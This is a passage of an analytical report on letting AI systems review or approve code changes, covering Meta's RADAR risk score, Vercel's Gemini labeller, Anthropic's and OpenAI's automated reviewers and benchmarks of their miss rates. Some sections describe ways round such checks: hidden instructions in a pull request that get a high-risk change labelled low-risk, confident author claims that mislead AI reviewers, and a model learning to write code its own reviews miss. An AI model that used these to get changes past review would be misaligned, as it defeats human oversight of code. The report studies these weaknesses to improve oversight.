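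The original model was a logistic regression that used about a dozen facts about each diff, such as how many files it changed, whether those files had been involved in an earlier incident, and how many diffs the author had landed before. It could not read the code, so it might flag a diff that only added a comment to a file with a history of incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes its replacement, a language model that Meta trained on past diffs. Each training example ended in a 1 if the diff had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. For a new diff, the model reads the title, the test plan and the code, and the risk score is the probability it assigns to a 1.

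Suppose a company lands 10,000 diffs and 20 of them cause incidents. If a score flags 1,000 diffs, including 12 of those 20, people can read a tenth of the diffs and see 60% of the ones that cause incidents. A random tenth would include about two, so the score finds six times as many. The eight incident-causing diffs it misses are among the 9,000 that it did not flag.

Those 9,000 diffs would still look very safe, because fewer than one in 1,000 causes an incident. Among the flagged diffs, 12 in 1,000 do, which is a 13-fold difference before any review.

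Abreu and colleagues tested the real score on 181,052 diffs that closed between July and October 2023 in one part of Meta, 305 of which had caused incidents. Meta's experts had traced each incident to its cause by hand, which is more reliable than the usual method of guessing from later fixes.

| Share of diffs flagged as riskiest | Incidents among them, logistic regression | Incidents among them, language model | Language model compared with a random choice | Incidents left in unflagged diffs, language model |
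|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 5.2 times better | 73.8% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 4.2 times better | 57.7% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1.8 times better | 11.5% |

The riskiest tenth of diffs accounted for 42% of the incidents, close to the 40% assumed in the first section's example of a risk ranking. A team that reviewed only that tenth would read about 140 diffs for each one that caused an incident. If reviewers noticed half of the faults behind these incidents, they would prevent about 21% of all incidents.

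The test data predates most agent-written code. Abreu and colleagues warn that the model may become less accurate as software development changes and may need periodic retraining. Training on incidents rather than on what reviewers find lets Meta learn about some of the faults in unreviewed diffs, because a diff can cause an incident whether or not anybody read it. But close review of a high-scoring diff may prevent an incident, and a model trained on the results could then rate similar diffs as safe.

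### One diff through RADAR

In May 2026 Meta described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which uses the score to help decide which diffs can land without human review. Over the previous year, the number of diffs per developer had risen by 51%, and the amount of code in each diff landed by a person had roughly doubled. Meta attributed more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

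Suppose an agent deletes an unused function. RADAR first sorts the diff by its source. Here the source is a runbook, a predefined set of instructions that a system called RACER uses to generate diffs. Before any of a runbook's diffs can skip human review, RADAR checks the runbook's safety record over the past 60 days and a list of exclusions. Meta also caps the number of diffs a runbook can produce in a day, at between 10 and 2,000, to limit how many times an agent can repeat a mistake in the runbook before somebody notices.

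The diff then has to satisfy fixed rules. It must not be open-source, require additional reviewers or touch code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. The runbook must also have gone through an approval process, and Meta only considers automation with a record of safe, uncontroversial changes.

The next check is the risk score. A diff from a runbook with an established safety record qualifies if its score is among the safest 50%, while diffs from other runbooks and AI tools must be among the safest 20%. These thresholds apply in one part of Meta and its partner organisations, and other parts can set their own. Meta also says that the same part of the company effectively bypasses the score for automated diffs and relies on the AI reviewer, which is hard to reconcile with the thresholds unless the settings changed.

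A percentile threshold also limits the share of diffs that qualify without limiting how dangerous they are. If Meta recalculates the percentiles as new diffs arrive, the safest half will always qualify, even if the agents' work gets worse overall.

A language model then reads the changed code. It treats refactoring, removing unused code, extra logging and updates to tests as generally safe. If it finds any sign of risk, such as a change to business rules that needs human judgement, it sends the diff to a person. It can accept the diff only if it rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10 for every change. A rating of 8 does not necessarily mean the model is right 80% of the time.

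An accepted diff still waits before landing, so that a human reviewer has time to reject it. Each team can adjust the delay, but Meta does not say how long it usually lasts or how often anyone objects. If a runbook produces ten diffs a day, somebody might well look at them. At 2,000 a day, people could not read them all, and the absence of an objection would be very weak evidence that anybody had looked.

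Some other automated diffs come from a fixed script that makes the same mechanical edit in many places. People approve the script once, and its diffs can then land without a risk score or an AI review. Larger edits that a language model generates skip the runbook checks but still need an acceptable risk score and the AI reviewer's approval.

### Deferred review for diffs that people submit

RADAR has separate rules for diffs submitted by people, even though an agent may have written much of the code. The author must have an eligible job and belong to an on-call rotation, the group of engineers who respond when something breaks. Interns qualify after 60 days. The diff must not change certain files or contain certain phrases, and by default its risk score must be among the safest 5%. If it also passes the AI review, the author can land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards.

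RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether the diff needs the later review. If the diff meets them, no human reviewer has to read it, though its author can still choose to wait for a colleague's review.

Meta does not report how soon people did the deferred reviews or what they found. Those findings would give some idea of what the automated checks miss. However, they could overstate the number of defects in the diffs that skip review entirely, because those diffs have passed stricter criteria.

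### What the incident rate shows

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. Meta reports that RADAR-reviewed diffs had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other diffs. It does not publish the rates or the number of incidents.

The incident rate in the 2023 test data was 0.17%. At that rate, 535,290 diffs would cause about 900 incidents, and a fiftieth of that is about 18. The true number could be quite different, because the 2023 rate comes from one part of the company.

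The comparison with other diffs provides little evidence about human review, because RADAR had filtered out the riskier ones. In the 2023 test, the half of diffs that scored as safer contained 11.5% of the incidents, so a diff in that half was almost eight times less likely to cause one than a diff in the other half. Peer review was part of Meta's normal process then, so people had generally reviewed the diffs in both halves, and sorting by score alone produced the gap.

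If the score still works that well, the other filters need to account for only a further factor of about six to reach one fiftieth. They favour simple jobs such as deleting unused code, exclude sensitive systems and send people anything the AI reviewer flags as risky. These filters do offer protection, and the low incident rate is good evidence that RADAR can pick out safe diffs. But the rate does not show how many more faults people would have caught if they had read those diffs.

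Meta acknowledges that it did not assign diffs to RADAR at random. It also examined how RADAR affects knowledge sharing through review, and concluded that the loss has been small so far because RADAR reviews different kinds of diffs from the ones people typically review. That difference is also a reason not to compare the two groups' incident rates directly.

The rates also cover all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not land. People may have landed some of these later, and their authors may have abandoned others, which could not then cause incidents. In the extreme case where none of them landed, the incident rate for the diffs RADAR landed would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs, rather than one fiftieth. But if people landed most of them, some of the incidents counted against RADAR may come from diffs it did not approve.

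Meta's experts examined every incident that came from RADAR-reviewed diffs and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is stronger evidence than the ratio because it directly concerns what human review would have added. But the experts were judging with hindsight, there may have been only a handful of incidents, and they did not examine faults that never caused one.

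Meta could measure the effect of human review by sending people a random half of the diffs that RADAR is ready to land. It does not appear to have done this, or to have had people read a random share of the diffs that RADAR landed. Incidents are too rare to be a good outcome to measure in such a trial. If RADAR's incident rate is a fiftieth of the 2023 rate, each group would need roughly 700,000 diffs to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the incident rate. It would be far more practical to count the defects that readers find in a few hundred randomly chosen diffs, as described in the section on random sampling.

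### Relaxing the threshold

At one point Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, doubling the share of diffs eligible on this test. Meta reports that RADAR's approval rate rose to 60% but does not give the earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unclear.

Meta says safety did not get worse, citing the same one-third and one-fiftieth figures. Those figures cover all 535,290 diffs, including those from before the change, so they might not reveal a worse record among the later diffs. If the score works at all, risk probably rose somewhat, because diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles should be more dangerous than those below the 25th. The number of incidents among eligible diffs would then more than double, though from a low level. Checking this would require Meta to report the newly eligible diffs separately.

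Meta says the median time to close a diff was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Meta may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% lower, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70% lower. Meta separately reports that the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Easy diffs would probably have closed faster under human review too, so RADAR may not account for all of either difference.

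### What extra attention the riskiest diffs get

Letting safe diffs skip human review is useful only if people use the time saved well. Meta has tested part of this in a randomised trial, which also shows that it can randomly assign diffs to different kinds of review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) describes the trial, which covered 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% over five weeks. Half went through the usual review. For the other half, Meta automatically assigned an additional reviewer, and diff authors had to give a reason if they tried to land a diff without dealing with the risk warning.

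Diffs with an additional reviewer got 6% more comments, and their authors abandoned them 13% more often, but the time reviewers spent actively looking at them rose by only 1%. Assigning another person to a risky diff evidently does not ensure that they will read it at length.

The final version was also 9.6% more likely to fall below the high-risk threshold. Authors may have made their code safer, for instance by making it easier to switch off. But the score is only a prediction, and authors had a reason to lower it because a lower score cleared the warning. Paraspatki and colleagues do not report whether the diffs caused fewer incidents.

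Choosing better reviewers seemed to matter more. Some engineers had complained that the additional reviewers did not know the code well enough, so Meta built a new recommender that gave more weight to recent and substantial work with the same files and author. In a second trial, on 5,372 diffs, reviewers spent 11% more time reading than under the old system. The total number of comments did not change significantly.

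*Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) describes another Meta system, which writes new tests for each diff with the aim of making them fail. One version infers what the change is for and targets the places where it might go wrong. Another treats every diff as faulty and looks for any difference in behaviour. Rules and several language models screen out likely false alarms before an engineer sees the result. Unlike a high score, which is only a reason to look harder, a failing test gives the engineer a particular behaviour to judge.

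### Incidents across Meta

Other evidence about Meta in 2026 is less reassuring than RADAR's results, though none of it concerns RADAR directly. In *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters that internal data suggested AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains the company had hoped for. According to TechSpot, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while new or upgraded features reaching users rose 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, according to internal posts.

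If those figures cover the same systems, incidents per code change fell by more than half, which fits RADAR's low incident rate. But the figures do not show which incidents came from AI-written code, or whether any came from diffs that nobody had read.

The Instagram security breach, in which attackers took over 20,225 accounts between April and May 2026, is not usable evidence against automated approval. Gergely Orosz wrote in his newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, that AI-written changes reviewed only by AI had been very common at Meta in recent months, and that the change behind the breach looked like one of them. Owen (2026) checked the public record in *The Instagram Breach Is Documented. 'AI Wrote the Code' Is Not* and found nothing to support the claim about the breach's cause. In its notification, Meta attributed the breach to a bug that failed to check an email address during a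 password reset, and did not mention AI.

### Vercel before the trial

Vercel's trial was much smaller, but its comparison was better because it set low-risk changes against other low-risk changes. It covered one of the web hosting company's largest repositories, which contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Developers open more than 400 pull requests there in an average week, and until the trial a person had to approve every one. Pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready.

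Much of that approval looked cursory. Phamous and colleagues found that 52% of approvals came with no comments, and that people approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. They concluded that mandatory review was already "theater". The quick approvals support that conclusion, but five minutes can be plenty for a small change, such as a button's colour, and 48% of reviews did produce comments.

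Phamous and colleagues distinguish between agreeing on what to build and checking that the code works. They argue that most changes in a mature program need only the checking, and that AI can do this well. They do not report how many of the pull requests were written by agents, so their results apply to the whole repository, not to agent-written code in particular.

### An AI label that decides who reads

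Vercel used Google's Gemini model to label each pull request as high or low risk from its code, title and description. High-risk changes include those to logins, payments, security, infrastructure and data integrity. Styling, documentation, tests and refactors usually count as low risk. The model must quote lines from the change and explain its reasoning before labeling it, so that it bases the decision on the code and not just the title.

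Some rules override the label. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always labeled high-risk, and changes to protected parts of the program always need human approval. Vercel also never auto-approves changes from first-time contributors or other untrusted accounts.

The trial had three phases. In the first, the model labelled pull requests without affecting what happened to them, and Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions until the labels were accurate enough. In the second, the model posted its label and reasons on every pull request, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, low-risk pull requests were approved automatically, while high-risk ones still needed a person's approval. Engineers could ask for a review of any change.

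The model labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk. The remaining 8% and 7% could merge without human review unless another rule stopped them. Phamous and colleagues say they tuned the model to prefer false alarms, because an unnecessary review does less harm than a dangerous change that nobody reads. But it also labels a change low-risk by default when it finds no evidence of danger in the code. This is a weakness with subtle security flaws, which may not look suspicious to a reader.

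Someone could also try to trick the model by hiding instructions in the code or the description. Vercel strips invisible characters from the text and does not let the model run code or open files, so it can only return a label. Phamous and colleagues say the worst outcome of a successful attack is that one low-risk pull request gets automatic approval. But an attacker would more likely get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk, which could be much worse. The rules on protected code and untrusted accounts reduce that danger but do not remove it.

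Vercel decided in advance to stop the trial if the revert rate tripled from its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks of released versions tripled, or if the team turned against the system. The revert limit was generous. Vercel had 400 pull requests a week, and 58% of them skipped review. If the revert rate for the rest stayed the same, about 6% of the skipped ones would have had to be reverted before the overall rate tripled. Vercel also had a stricter limit of 1% for the pull requests that skipped review.

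### What happened at Vercel

Phamous and colleagues report that 58% of the repository's pull requests now merge without a human reviewer, but the share in their detailed counts must be lower. Of 1,184 low-risk pull requests, 671 (57%) skipped review, and the high-risk ones still needed approval. The 58% may describe low-risk pull requests only, or it may come from a later period when more people used the system.

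Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped human review. It reverted two of the 513 that people did review, or 0.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates were far below the repository's usual 1.7%, so most of the improvement came from selecting low-risk changes, as the score's results at Meta would suggest.

This is fairer than comparing RADAR's diffs with all the others at Meta, but Vercel did not choose at random which low-risk changes to review. Engineers may have asked for a review when they felt unsure, which would put harder changes in the reviewed group. Reviewers also left no comments on 70% of the 513 pull requests they reviewed, so the result is closer to a comparison between no review and a quick approval than to a test of careful reading.

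Vercel's average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Its engineers also merged more of their work in the evenings and at weekends, when they no longer had to wait for a colleague to be online. Meta has used its risk score to hold back the riskiest 5% of diffs at weekends, because fewer engineers are available to fix a fault. Vercel does not report whether faults took longer to fix outside working hours.

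Some evidence suggests that reviewers spent the time they saved on riskier work. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6%. Some of that increase may come from the labels themselves, since reviewers are more likely to comment on security when a label warns them that a change affects it. The share of high-risk pull requests that people approved with little or no scrutiny barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

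During the trial, one change was rolled back after it caused an incident by altering how the site redirected visitors. The model had labelled the change high-risk and sent it to a person, who reviewed and approved it.

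## Anthropic: an automated reviewer on nearly every pull request

Vercel uses an AI model to sort changes so that people can skip the ones it judges safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an AI system read nearly every pull request for defects. When Anthropic announced the system in March 2026, a person still had to approve each change. By July, its Claude Code team trusted the automated reviewer enough to stop requiring human review for some parts of the product. Whether that trust is justified depends largely on how many defects the reviewer finds, and Anthropic has published little evidence about that.

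### How Code Review works

Anthropic used Code Review on its own code for months before offering it to customers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes several AI agents that look for bugs in parallel when a developer opens a pull request. The agents then check the suspected bugs, discard false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The developer gets one summary comment, plus comments on the affected lines. Large or complex changes get more agents and a deeper read than trivial ones.

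The average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The team in the running example would pay roughly $2,000 a week to have its 100 pull requests reviewed. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need 50 hours to read the same code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes an AI researcher, Nir Zabari, who complained that Anthropic gave no technical details, such as what each agent looks for.

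Code Review only comments on pull requests, and Anthropic said in March that approving them was "still a human call". It described a one-line change to a production service, of a kind that usually gets quick approval. Code Review flagged the change as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer fixed it before merging and said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it on their own.

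### What the March 2026 figures measure

Anthropic said that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, or tripled. The share of pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% before Code Review to 54% afterwards.

ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'* took the 16% to mean comments from human reviewers. Anthropic didn't say who wrote the comments in either figure, but Code Review presumably wrote most of the additional ones. The increase therefore doesn't show that people read more code, and they may have commented on less of it. If the number of pull requests also tripled and people commented on as many as before, a human share of 16% would have fallen to about 5%, and the 54% figure wouldn't show the drop. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written human comment nearly halved while AI review spread.

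Code Review found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. It found an average of 7.5 issues in the larger pull requests and 0.5 in the smaller ones. Per line, however, it found more in the smaller ones, since those averages work out to more than 10 issues per 1,000 changed lines, compared with fewer than 7.5 in the larger ones. Human reviewers at Cisco also found fewer defects per line in longer changes. Long changes may have fewer defects per line because some of their code has only moved from one file to another, or Code Review may miss a larger share of their defects.

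Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure measures false alarms, and it may understate them, since an engineer who ignores a wrong comment might not mark it. It doesn't measure missed defects. If a batch of changes has 100 defects and an automated reviewer reports 30 of them and nothing else, none of its findings is incorrect, but it has missed 70 defects. A company could lower the figure by restricting the reviewer to the most obvious bugs, but the reviewer would then miss more defects.

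### Bugs that got past the reviewers

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes. In June it reported in *When AI builds itself* that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached production.

All of these bugs had already got past Anthropic's checks at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most, and the reviewer could catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. But a test like this may count a warning as a catch when a busy engineer would have dismissed it. Anthropic didn't say how many incidents there were or how many other comments the reviewer produced.

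Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. It says human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In its March announcement, Anthropic said review was already a bottleneck, and Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, also called it one.

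One bug from that spring got past both human and automated reviewers. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to it. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every turn from then on. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed multiple human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic began investigating because users complained, and it took more than a week to find the cause.

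It then ran Code Review again on the pull requests responsible. When Anthropic also provided the other repositories needed to understand the change, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, but it suggests that what an automated reviewer finds depends on both the model and how much of the surrounding code it is given. Anthropic responded by adding support for additional repositories in Code Review.

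### Which changes a person still reads

In July 2026, Willison asked Cat Wu, the head of product for Claude Code, and her colleague Thariq Shihipar whether a human reviews every line of Claude Code before it reaches users. They said it depends on the change (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

Important areas, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model), have code owners, who are responsible for their quality and must approve any pull request that touches them. Owners manually review all the most critical changes to the product's core. Code Review runs on every pull request and often does most of the reviewing. It does all the reviewing for a growing number of changes to what Wu called the "outer layers".

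Wu said the team took more than six months to get there. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then dropped human review for particular files once it saw that Code Review was "catching 100% of the issues there". Whenever a pull request causes an incident, the team works out how Code Review could have caught the problem and adds the pull request to a set of test cases. The team adopts new versions of Code Review and new models only after they do well on that set.

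This is more careful than switching off human review all at once, and it puts people's time where a mistake would matter most. But the evidence is hard to judge, because Wu didn't say how many issues the 100% covered or how the team knew about them. If the team compared Code Review with human reviewers, a defect that both missed would not have counted against either. Even if Code Review caught all of 50 known issues, its miss rate on issues of that kind could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026), a written version of the conversation, treats the 100% as a local reason for trusting the reviewer, not as a claim that it detects every possible defect.

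As in PagerDuty's design, the comparison ends when people stop reading those files. After that, the team learns about missed defects mainly from incidents, and its test set contains only failures it already knows about. Wu and Shihipar didn't mention having people read a random sample of the outer-layer changes.

Much of this code comes from Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's Slack channels and can, for example, watch for bug reports and open pull requests to fix the bugs. Wu said that an internal version lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Not all of these skip human review, because any that touch the system prompt still need its owner's approval. Anthropic hasn't published the share of changes that fall in the outer layers, so outsiders can't work out how many of the team's changes get human review.

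Wu's account is hard to reconcile with a statement about the whole company by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton says that Claude Tag merges more than half of all Anthropic's code, with human engineers "owning final approval". He may have been describing the general rule, and Wu an exception. Or a person may still approve outer-layer changes that only Code Review has read. In that case, as at the startup Bashi AI, the approval records wouldn't show which changes a human had read.

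### OpenAI's reviewer and the risk of relying on it

OpenAI also has an AI system read all of its own pull requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how they trained this reviewer as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They chose to let it miss somewhat more defects in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth posting, in their account, only if this quantity is positive:

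P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take five hours to deal with later, checking the comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm tries the developer's patience enough to count as another half hour lost. The comment is then worth posting if it has more than about an 18% chance of being right. Below that, the reviewer should not post it, even though up to about one in six of these suspected bugs would be real. For a security flaw that would take 100 hours to deal with later, the threshold drops to about 1%. A review with no comments therefore means only that the system found nothing above the threshold for posting. This rule is sensible when a human is going to read the code anyway, but much less suitable when nobody else will.

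OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of its reviewer's comments. The other comments may have been wrong, or right but not worth acting on, and it can be hard to tell which. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz described several occasions when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour of digging that Codex was right. If engineers at Anthropic have the same trouble, they may have marked some correct findings as incorrect and accepted others that were wrong.

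Trębacz also warned that people at OpenAI were already coming to rely on the reviewer. Someone who sees its thumbs-up may assume the code is safe to release and stop being sceptical. She said unresolved issues weren't yet a prominent problem, but OpenAI needed to keep watching. She and her colleagues also wrote that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, but they gave no numbers. That would be encouraging, though follow-up fixes at the company He and colleagues studied showed how easily such a measure can miss a real change.

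An automated reviewer could also change what the human reviewer notices. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-generated reviews. They found more minor problems than they did without the help, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. If that result holds for newer models, adding up the defects that a person and an AI each find alone will overstate how many they find together.

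### How many defects automated reviewers miss

Yang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, also built one of the better tests of automated reviewers. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that a human reviewer had pointed out and the author had fixed before merging, and for bugs that people found only later. They traced each later bug to the pull request that introduced it. An AI reviewer then read the original pull request without being told that it contained a bug, and a panel of three language models judged whether any of the reviewer's top five findings matched the known bug. The panel agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 40.

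Other tests use different defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) matched 584 defects from a well-known collection of open-source bug reports to the pull requests that caused them. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into automated tests, then checked whether AI reviewers raised the same issues.

| Source | Problems to find | Share found |
|---|---|---:|
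| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that people caught before merging | 79.6% (best reviewer) |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that people found after merging | 64.2% (best reviewer) |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers raised | About 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Known defects from bug reports | About 33% (best reviewers) |
| Anthropic | Bugs behind claude.ai incidents | About a third |

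The results differ partly because the studies used different defects and different models. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 71.9% of the bugs overall. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%, so a miss rate can be out of date within months. Results also depend on the product. Pereira and colleagues found that Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, detected only 8.1% of the defects in their study.

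Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 pull requests from two large private repositories at one company, and performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and finding the others took knowledge of the rest of the program. That difference explained just a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes in training, which would inflate the open-source results.

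The large models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The AI reviewers rarely ran the code, and they sometimes accepted what the author had written about it. In one pull request, every model endorsed a faulty condition because the author had claimed in both a code comment and the description that it worked. An agent that writes a confident description of faulty code could mislead an automated reviewer in the same way.

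The AI reviewers had more difficulty with longer changes and with changes that mixed several kinds of file. They may be unable to find some types of defect at all. In *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the test by Pereira and colleagues, none of the four agents found any of the memory defects, which people usually diagnose from a running program. The agents did better on severe defects than on minor ones.

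Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the test, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% comes from the makeup of the test and doesn't measure how well people review, since half of the bugs are ones that people caught before merging and the other half are ones they let through. The AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the second half, which adds the other 32 points. The 64.2% is the useful number because it shows that an AI reviewer can find many bugs that people missed.

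Even a weak automated reviewer may catch more than a person who has time for only a tenth of the code. In the running example, 20,000 lines contain 100 defects, and a person with five hours and a 70% yield catches 7 of them. An automated reviewer that reads everything and finds a third of the defects catches 33, and one with Gemini Code Assist's yield would catch 8. If the person and the reviewer that finds a third miss defects independently, together they catch about 38 and leave about 62 in the merged code, nearly all in lines that no person read. These benchmarks may not represent a team's own defects, and a finding helps only if somebody acts on it. But the comparison explains why a company would want such a reviewer on every pull request, despite its misses.

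Yang and colleagues conclude that teams should let AI review replace human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes. The Claude Code team's split between core and outer layers roughly matches that advice, if the outer layers really are low-stakes.

### Whether a model misses its own mistakes

After Anthropic's announcement, one user quoted by InfoQ objected that Claude was now both writing the code and reviewing it. Trębacz raised the same concern about Codex, where one model does both jobs. A model that misunderstands a library might write a bug and then miss it in review for the same reason. It might even learn to write code in ways that its own reviews don't catch.

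Suppose a coding agent catches half of its own mistakes, and a separate reviewer working alone would also catch half of them. If their misses are independent, a quarter of the mistakes survive both checks. If they have exactly the same blind spots, half survive, because the reviewer can catch only the mistakes the agent already caught.

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues tested their AI reviewer on real code and found that it caught a smaller share of known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people. The difference grew when they gave the reviewer less computing time. Pull request authors also acted on 46% of its comments when Codex had written all the code, compared with 53% when people had written it. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could come from blind spots that the reviewer shares with Codex, but Codex may also have already fixed its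 easier mistakes, leaving harder ones for the reviewer. The known bugs in the first test had been found by an earlier AI reviewer and confirmed by people, so the test probably left out any mistake that OpenAI's models consistently overlook.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by models from different companies. Each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, contained five planted errors. A single review by Claude in a fresh session did about as well as one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the two models found partly different errors, and one review from each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

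That seems to favour a second model, though two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may just have been better at reviewing some of this material. Song also couldn't verify all the records of Claude's reviews, and discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. More importantly, the errors were planted, not made by Claude while trying to get the work right, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether Claude overlooks its own kind of mistake.

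Other research indirectly supports the worry. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reviews work on AI-written tests. In that work, the models' errors were tightly clustered while people's were widely spread, and the tests tended to repeat the blind spots of the model that wrote them. None of the studies the paper covers tested a model reviewing code it had written with no outside check, which is the case that matters most here.

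Using a different company's model may help less than it seems. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues that tested more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped.

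## Output too large to read: OpenAI's million-line product and the Bun port

At Anthropic, code owners still read the most critical changes to Claude Code. In two other projects, agents wrote so much code so quickly that nobody could have read most of it carefully. A team at OpenAI built a product from scratch, and one developer supervised the translation of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. Both projects relied mainly on tests, fixed rules and AI reviewers. Tests were a much better substitute for reading in Bun's case, because the agents were copying an existing program.

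### Six hours of reading a day

Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote none of the code. OpenAI's Codex wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and the scripts that manage the repository. Between late August 2025 and early 2026, it produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day.

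A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request, so each engineer's agents added about 2,300 lines a day. Reading those would take nearly six hours at 400 lines an hour, or almost twelve at the 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk's data supports. The actual amount to review was probably higher, because these are net figures. A pull request that replaced 500 lines with 520 adds only 20 to the total, but a reviewer would have to read all 520. But some of the million lines are documentation, which people can read faster than code.

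Output then rose. Lopopolo told Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview published in April 2026, that each engineer reached five to ten pull requests a day in January, after a new model came out. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports 70 a week by June. Tessl also gives the earlier rate as 3.5 a week, not 3.5 a day, but that can't be right. Even seven engineers working at that rate for five months would have produced only about 540 pull requests. If pull requests stayed the same size, the reading load grew like this:

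| Pull requests per engineer per day | New lines a day | Hours to read them at 400 lines an hour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5 | 2,300 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3,300 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 6,700 | 16.7 |
| 14 (70 in a five-day week) | 9,300 | 23.3 |

### How human review shrank

At first the engineers paid close attention to the code, because Codex often failed to put the pieces of a feature together. According to Tessl, they could no longer keep up once the third engineer joined. Pull requests also waited longer for a reviewer, and large changes then conflicted with one another. By February 2026 human review was optional, and agents did almost all the reviewing.

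Latent Space's headline in April was "0% human review", but in the interview Lopopolo said, "Most of the human review is post merge at this point". Review was mostly deferred, and people still looked at some changes before they were merged. Lopopolo described a tool called Symphony, which runs the agents and can pass a finished pull request to a person, who either accepts it or has an agent start again from scratch. He expects this decision to take little effort, and he described glancing at a change before approving it.

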